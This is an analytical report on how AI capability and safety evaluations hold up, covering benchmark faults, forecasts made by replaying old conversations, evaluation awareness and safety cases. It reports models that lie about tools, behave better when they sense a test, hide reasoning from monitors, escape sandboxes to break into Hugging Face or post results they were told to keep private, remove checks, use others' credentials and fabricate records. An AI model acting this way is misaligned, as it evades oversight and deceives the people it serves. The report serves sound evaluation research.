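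In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that the audit behind this decision found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. The roughly 82 faulty problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

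Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised repairs raise it, so the score alone cannot show how good the model is at programming. Faulty tests also matter more as models improve, because once leading models solve most of the sound problems, a further gain of a few points may mean only that a model has become better at passing the faulty tests.

In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, and withdrew its earlier recommendation of that benchmark. Benchmarks outside coding have flawed tasks too. The study Caban cites found them in seven of the ten agent benchmarks it examined. In τ-bench, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' accuracy and made the models look less overconfident, because some of their correct answers had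 been marked wrong against a faulty answer key.

Testers can catch many of these errors before they publish. For every task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the marking program has to give full marks to the engineer's solution and zero to the unchanged software. For 35 tasks it also has to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it has to reject a deliberate cheat. Checking that a different valid solution passes would have been useful for the hidden tests in METR's suite. A buyer can ask any vendor whether its benchmark had similar checks.

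### Studies of people using the systems

Even a sound test of an agent leaves out the people who work with it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on its usual measure but fell short in some other way. In some cases, the measure was a poor substitute for what users needed. For instance, code from GitHub Copilot can pass its tests and still have security flaws, which one study found in about 40% of Copilot's output. In other cases, researchers measured how people did with the tool but not what they could do later without it. Averages also hid differences between groups, as when personalised teaching software helped weaker students less than stronger ones.

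Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases in which a good score misled, so their collection shows several ways this can happen but not how often it does. Several of the systems are not language models, including a hospital alarm for sepsis and a score that predicts reoffending. Some entries are not studies of use. The entry on AI summaries, for example, bases its conclusion that they probably harm learning on older research about memory. The Copilot study used programming situations chosen because security flaws were likely, so 40% is not the rate of security flaws in everyday code.

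Some of the cases include real benefits. Students who used tutoring software improved about as much as students with human tutors on the kinds of problem they had practised, although few studies checked whether the gains carried over to other problems. A randomised trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, found that symptoms eased after two to three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found only weak and mixed evidence of longer-term benefits. The tutoring and Woebot results are older than today's language models.

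Controlled studies of whether AI tools make programmers more productive have had mixed results. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In field experiments by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers who used a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most.

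These results are compatible because an expert on a familiar project has less to gain from suggestions than a newcomer, and because the experiments counted finished pieces of work while METR timed each task. The tools in both were also much weaker than current agents, so we can't predict the effect of a 2026 model from either figure. The gap between how fast METR's developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is still useful to know, because many firms judge these tools by asking staff whether they save time.

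METR has since found this kind of trial harder to run. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers' expectations that AI would speed up their work had begun to affect the study. If developers withhold the tasks on which they most want to use AI, the trial will understate its benefit. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they get done in a day.

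Andrew Bean led a randomised trial of medical advice from language models with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they would normally turn to at home. When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

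Part of the loss occurred because people left out important details in the conversations or did not pick out the right suggestion from the reply. Newer models may ask better questions, but HealthBench would not show whether they do because it uses prepared conversations.

### What a buyer would have to test

The evidence supports some of the claims developers make about performance. A model that completes a task at least once, on a sound test and without cheating, can do that kind of task. Its average score across many tasks is a fair estimate of how well it will do on similar tasks in the same set-up. A large lead over another model is also informative if the testers used the same harness for both and the work is similar to the test tasks.

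A claim that a system can work unattended needs evidence from tests that repeat each task. In the business test, the best models succeeded on every attempt for fewer than half the tasks. A system that fails on one task in ten can still be a good assistant because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a person reviews its work before it is used. Whether it saves time depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes by hand, and an agent does it correctly 90% of the time. If checking takes 5 minutes, the employee spends an average of 8 minutes per task, including the time to redo the agent's failures. If checking takes 28 minutes, the average is 31 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

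Leaderboards don't report how long it takes to check a model's output, so a firm has to measure this with its own staff, in the kind of field test that Schwartz and colleagues call for.

A hotel that wants an agent to change bookings could start by testing it on 60 randomly chosen past requests. It would run the agent on a copy of its booking system, with the hotel's own rules and tools, and check the resulting records rather than the agent's account of them. If the agent handled all 60 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such requests would be about 5%. Running each request five times would show which ones give unstable results, but the sample size would still be 60, not 300. Rewording some requests would show whether the agent depends on a particular phrasing.

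The hotel would then need to compare staff working alone with staff using the agent, and record the total time, including checks and corrections, and the errors that reach guests. If employees are supposed to take over when the agent fails, the hotel should also check from time to time that they can still do the job without it. A change in the model version, harness or booking rules would be a reason to run the 60 requests again.

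## Do safety results hold after release?

To test a model's safety before release, a developer can take conversations that people had with its previous model, generate new replies with the unreleased model, and count the harmful or dishonest ones. After release, it counts such replies in the new model's real conversations. OpenAI has done this for several GPT-5 models, so readers can compare a safety forecast with what happened later.

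### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method called Deployment Simulation in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The OpenAI researchers pick a user's message at random from past conversations and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each kind they do track, the researchers write marking instructions and then leave them unchanged. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies the instructions to every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. Starting one week after release, the researchers sample real replies for two weeks, and the same grader marks them.

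The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and OpenAI first removed identifying information. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts apply to ordinary chat, so a company that runs its own agent on the same model can't assume they apply to its work.

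The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and sexual content. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because they registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After its release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses these new forecasts. Nobody could have fitted them to the results, but they also weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

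### How good were the forecasts?

Across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
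|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been very useful because it predicted that lying about tools would triple. The last two would have misled OpenAI. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

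Knowing whether a behaviour will become more or less common may be enough to make a decision about release. The researchers compared Deployment Simulation's forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests in OpenAI's system cards that uses real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

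That comparison makes the older tests look somewhat worse than they are. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests gave no direction of change. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the small changes are included as well, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

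An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). The researchers had registered a prediction that it would do better. It did well on lying about tools but badly on fabricated facts, and the two offset each other in the average.

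The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did in eight of 11 categories. However, using the previous model's rate means forecasting no change, which must be wrong by at least that factor in these categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The evidence supports using the simulation to look for large changes, but not preferring its rate to the previous model's for every behaviour.

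OpenAI was testing its own method on data that outsiders can't see, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. The results are more credible because Williams and colleagues reported the failed prediction prominently and disclosed two mistakes that they found after seeing the results. One mistake was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

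Using a single grader is a further weakness. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all lies, it will do so in both the simulated and the real replies, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones. The factor of 1.5 is therefore the gap between two rates measured by the same grader, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be further from the forecast.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates in real use, but this one often didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch came from a difference between the replay software and the real product's software, which they have since corrected. If they are right, forecasts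 for later models should be considerably more accurate.

### What the replays leave out

OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so a simulation that shows no such failure can't rule it out.

New kinds of misbehaviour are also a problem, because someone has to notice them before a grader can count them. Calculator hacking is the only new kind that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations from this period. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, and the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about three in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every behaviour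 that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence for that is one fairly common behaviour that the audit found in hindsight.

Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists. The method simulates only one reply, although the researchers found no clear gain from simulating several.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and accounts. If an unreleased agent worked on live systems, it could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. For about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff, a second language model therefore simulated the tools' responses. A third model was then given a real record and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the second model had a copy of the code, the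 original record, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

This is good evidence that the replays look realistic to a model of that generation. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI warned that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, so the simulation must improve as they do.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. An outside group could use this method to look for a large difference between two companies' chatbots, though the researchers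 tested it only on OpenAI's models.

### When a model recognises a test

One reason to replay real conversations is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the test as a puzzle or misunderstands what the testers want may look less safe. Other models may notice the test and behave the same.

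Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in several ways. In one, they showed the model complete records and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. In another, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning during the task for metagaming, meaning thoughts about how someone would grade or supervise it.

| Source of the records | Identified as a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
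|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |

(Scheming means secretly working towards goals that the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.)

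When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every ordinary test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It identified almost all the AIME problems as tests, but its reasoning while solving them rarely mentioned grading. Its reasoning mentioned being tested most often in the safety tests, where such thoughts are most likely to affect the result. Counting these mentions misses anything the model notices but doesn't write down. The model judged replays to be tests about as often as it did real conversations, which gives replays a clear advantage over tests written from scratch.

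Metagaming can increase without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that it became more common in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Several results support the common worry that models behave better when they notice a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their evaluation awareness, and less when researchers added it. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar pattern in three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. The *SayDo* result is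 weaker evidence that suspecting a test causes safer behaviour, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more cautiously. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the correct response might be to refuse. It then concluded that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

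*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But the two versions of the task differed only in that line, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour on this task.

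Developers don't always estimate the size of this effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that included evidence from the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, that evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the audit's results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

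### Worse in the test than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction when they compared a safety test with actual use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI in November, examines how agents respond when they meet a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models studied did worse in the test than in similar situations in production, the industry's term for real use.

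The test overestimated how often the agents would ignore warnings in real use by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

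Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it infers for the test. The models respected the warning in 46.1% of all attempts. The figure was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection. The low figure makes sense because the right response to a planted instruction is to ignore it, so a model that mistakes a genuine warning for one will ignore the warning.

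The attempts with correct guesses may have involved clearer warnings, so these figures alone don't establish the cause. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, in which telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation didn't significantly change performance. Naming the correct objective or a wrong one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions.

This fits the change that peralice saw in Fable 5.2. The line added to that task announced a benchmark and stated that it measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. The models and tasks differed, though, so Fable 5.2 may simply be more sensitive to being told about a test.

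The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from harder situations in the test. Six models are also a small sample. According to OpenAI's December post, models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate. A reader can't correct such a score with a standard discount for evaluation awareness, because the bias can go either way. OpenAI has started to measure the gap between tests and production directly.

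### Inside and outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Test conditions also matter when the developer and an outside body test the same model. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted targets in OpenAI's authorised-scope test, which tempts models to do so. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in its own simulations, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off.

Neither set of conditions matches the product that customers use. OpenAI ran its scope test without the product's safeguards. The Institute tested the model with the classifiers off, so it could see what the model did where the product might have stopped it. A failure under those conditions is evidence about the model, but not about how often a customer's agent would fail in the same way.

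The two organisations also built different situations, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Astra could stay within its limits in every situation OpenAI designed and still attack a forbidden target in someone else's simulation. Outside tests are valuable partly because the developer didn't choose the situations and so couldn't have trained the model on them.

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks is closer to real work. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would account for some of the difference in flags.

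However, Astra also broke fewer security and safety restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests overall. A real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation, but Astra's misbehaviour may have fallen by less than half.

### Failures that earlier tests did not predict

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two sets of failures by models it was using internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which staff were using on a limited basis. It failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, in one case, OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

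A day later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails, were taking a test of hacking ability. They escaped the isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test.

The incident is weak evidence about the released version of Sol, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the protections that customers' versions have. It is stronger evidence about the limits of the testing. OpenAI relied on that environment to contain the agents, so it evidently did not expect them to get out. A hacking score measures whether a model can break into the targets it is given, and OpenAI could not have learned from even a very accurate score that the models would attack another company to find the answers. Deployment Simulation would probably not have predicted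 this either, because its forecasts came from chat replies, where a model has no comparable opportunity.

OpenAI built its test of whether models stay within their authorised scope only after the problems with the long-running model. A test based on a known failure is a good way to check whether later models repeat it, but it is less likely to reveal an unexpected one. After those problems, OpenAI also began to monitor whole tasks and gave users more control, which may help with failures that no test covers.

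OpenAI now also uses auditor agents to search for unknown failures. These agents change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. According to the December post, they have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, or made up records to replace lost data without telling the user. Because the search is adversarial, it can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

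### What logs and incident counts can show

Once people are using a model, its developer can study what it does in situations nobody designed, which is a good way to discover new kinds of failure. For example, a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. A test designer would probably not have thought of that misunderstanding.

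It is harder to use the same records to judge how safe a model is, or whether it is safer than another. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using self-driving cars as an example. Companies that tested these cars in California had to report disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer of these than one that tests in city traffic, even if its cars are no safer. National crash reports have a similar problem because they don't include the distance driven, and several reports can describe the same crash.

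A study of Waymo's cars made a fairer comparison, between their crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles and an estimated rate for human drivers. Its conclusion holds only for similar roads and conditions. The study also depended on mileage records that Waymo held, so outsiders would have had trouble doing it.

The equivalent of mileage for a language model is the number of tasks or conversations. Suppose one model causes 50 incidents in ten million tasks and another causes 20 in one million. The first has more incidents but a quarter of the rate. Someone who counted incidents in the news without accounting for the number of tasks would wrongly rank the first model as worse.

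Undetected failures can reverse a comparison as well. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's failures and flags 40 per million tasks, the real rate is 50 per million. If it catches only 30% of another model's failures and flags 30 per million, the real rate is 100. A developer can estimate the share its monitor catches by planting known failures, but the estimate may become out of date if a model gets better at avoiding detection. Some failures also have to be reported by people, who can't report errors they haven't noticed.

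The users and their requests also change. Suppose a model fails on one coding task in 1,000 but on only one chat in 100,000. If coding grows from 10% to 30% of requests, the overall failure rate rises from about 11 to 31 in 100,000, although the model is the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A month with fewer incidents is therefore weak evidence that a new model is better. Replaying the same conversations with both models removes this problem.

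Safeguards can hide what a model would have done without them. If a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon before the model replies, the log records the block but not whether the model would have refused. The low rate of harm is real and matters to the public, but it depends on the filter. A developer that wants to relax the filter for trusted customers would first need to replay the blocked requests without it, in a closed environment, and count how many the model answers.

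## How do developers argue from test results to release?

Developers have to base the decision to release a model on evidence that is incomplete and sometimes contradictory. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed that developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a kind of document already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A list of test results doesn't meet this definition, because readers still have to work out how the results support the conclusion. A written argument also lets critics challenge particular steps.

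### Four arguments for release

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Developers make the first three arguments today, and they usually add that the remaining risk is acceptable.

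| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous capability | Failures by skilled testers who had the safeguards off, good tools and enough time | One reproducible success, or a sign that the testers didn't get the model's best work |
| The model has the capability, but safeguards prevent harm | Attacks on the finished product by people who adapt to its defences | A reliable jailbreak, theft of the model's weights, or a model that evades its monitor |
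| The model is unlikely to misbehave | Propensity tests, and monitoring of real work | Misbehaviour in a new setting, or better behaviour only when the model recognises a test |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of how likely and how bad the harm would be, and a standard set in advance | An incident, new kinds of user, or an error in one of the other arguments |

A release usually depends on several of these arguments at once. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic argued that the model could not replace the experts needed to develop novel weapons, that safeguards covered the help it might give with known weapons, and that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour.

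For models that might help with known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. An outsider can hardly test that claim, because "low" does not specify a level of risk. If, to use invented figures, 100 groups a year seriously try to get help with a weapon, 2% of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help leads to a successful attack in 5% of those cases, the expected rate is one attack every ten years. Few people would call that low if each attack could kill thousands. The real figures could be far smaller. But multiplying average rates can also understate the risk, because the groups skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be the most likely to succeed afterwards.

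### Why "did not" is weaker than "cannot"

A single success proves that a model can do something. In September 2026, OpenAI used such successes to show that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence because the model might have seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

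A failure is harder to interpret, because poor test conditions or a refusal can produce the same result as a lack of ability. Anthropic allowed for this in its finding about Opus 5.5 and cyber attacks, writing only that it had so far seen "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI went beyond its evidence in some of its claims about what GPT-6 Astra could not do, including the claim that it could not hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography).

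A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. Testers reduce this risk through elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform at its best. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological weapons, it found that refusals lowered the scores on several tasks. It therefore took some scores from an earlier version trained without the safeguards, although even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

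Comparisons between models and people also depend on the resources each had. One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to predict how RNA sequences behave and to design new ones, and compares its results with those of 57 leading experts in the field. The experts were allowed two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the experts had two to ten times as many resources, based partly on wages of $150 to $250 an hour and a price of $50 for the tokens. This estimate is rough, since on those figures the wages alone would be six to 15 times the price of the tokens. It also doesn't show that the model would have done better with more resources. Anthropic could settle this by reporting the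 score at several token budgets, as the reviewers recommend. If the score stopped rising well before one million tokens, the limit would not have affected the result.

A test can also understate what a model would achieve with a competent person supervising it. In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology, partly because it wasted effort checking its own work and made tasks more elaborate than necessary. Mowshowitz disputes this reasoning in *Claude Opus 5*, citing a 24-hour study costing $10,000 in which the model idled for eight hours, which no sensible user would have allowed. He has a point about that kind of failure, because a user needs no biology to notice that a program has stopped working. A mistake that only an expert could notice would be better evidence that the model lacks the capability, since the user would still need the expert.

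Because elicitation is never perfect, a cautious developer adds a safety margin by setting the alarm below the level it considers dangerous. The margin must also cover improvements after release, such as better tools and prompts. In the invented STREAM example, a model's score rose from 47.3% to 63.7% under better conditions. A developer that expected a similar gain would have to set its alarm at least 16 points below the danger level. A developer can also add a margin by applying safeguards before anyone has shown they are necessary. Anthropic does this for known weapons and concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed the threshold.

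### How Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic classified Opus 5.5 as CB-1 (help with known chemical or biological weapons) but not as CB-2 (help with novel ones). To reach CB-2, a model must let a well-resourced team develop and deploy a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

The premises below combine Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 with its fuller account of Mythos 5.1, which it used for comparison. The numbering and labels are this report's reconstruction of the argument.

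| | Premise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mythos 5.1 scored above the level of concern on most of the automated tasks about known weapons. | Tests |
| 2 | Anthropic already treated less capable models as CB-1. | Comparison with earlier models |
| 3 | People who worked with Mythos 5.1 found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable figures and mistakes that only an expert would catch. | Expert judgement |
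| 4 | A model with these weaknesses cannot replace a world-leading specialist. | Anthropic's own judgement |
| 5 | Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations. | Tests and comparison |
| 6 | Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. | Comparison, probably with some expert judgement |

Premises 1, 2 and 5 support treating Opus 5.5 as CB-1, and premises 3 to 6 support keeping it below CB-2.

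The CB-1 conclusion is easier to accept, because a mistake would mostly mean unnecessary restrictions. Anthropic set its level of concern at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts the scores show whether the designs would work.

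The CB-2 conclusion depends much more on people's opinions. Experts rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. This fits the conclusion, but with so few chemists, one harsh or generous rating can change the chemistry result.

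The experts also gave specific reasons for their doubts, which are more informative than the ratings. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. It wrote that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then revised its plans when someone challenged it. It tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and the others carried them forward, so the model has not replaced the expert on a team that needs one to find its mistakes.

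Another of Anthropic's exercises had less reassuring results. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best team with a generalist beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

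That is close to what CB-2 describes, but the exercise is limited evidence. Only five teams took part, and all of them had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed. The plant disease experts were specialists, but not necessarily among the few best in the world. They also noticed that some of the proposed resistance genes would interfere with one another, which the model did not mention, so they kept a small advantage over it. Planning a defence on paper also leaves out the laboratory work and testing that a real weapon would require.

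Anthropic also concedes that its choice of test model weakens its evidence. Participants generally used the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, which may show poorer judgement than the released version. The company is working on a remedy. If it succeeds, some of the reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 could disappear without any new model.

The comparison with Opus 5.5 is also uncertain. Anthropic found no improvement on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, which leaves open whether the model improved on the others. Small differences between models can depend on the test software. Mythos 5 outscored Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version.

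Small differences between successive models can also add up to a large change that no single comparison shows. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 only modestly better than Mythos 5. But in *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 card that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision to keep Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The case for Opus 5.5 therefore relies on two small steps from a model that was already near the threshold. It would be more convincing if Anthropic also compared each model with a world-leading specialist.

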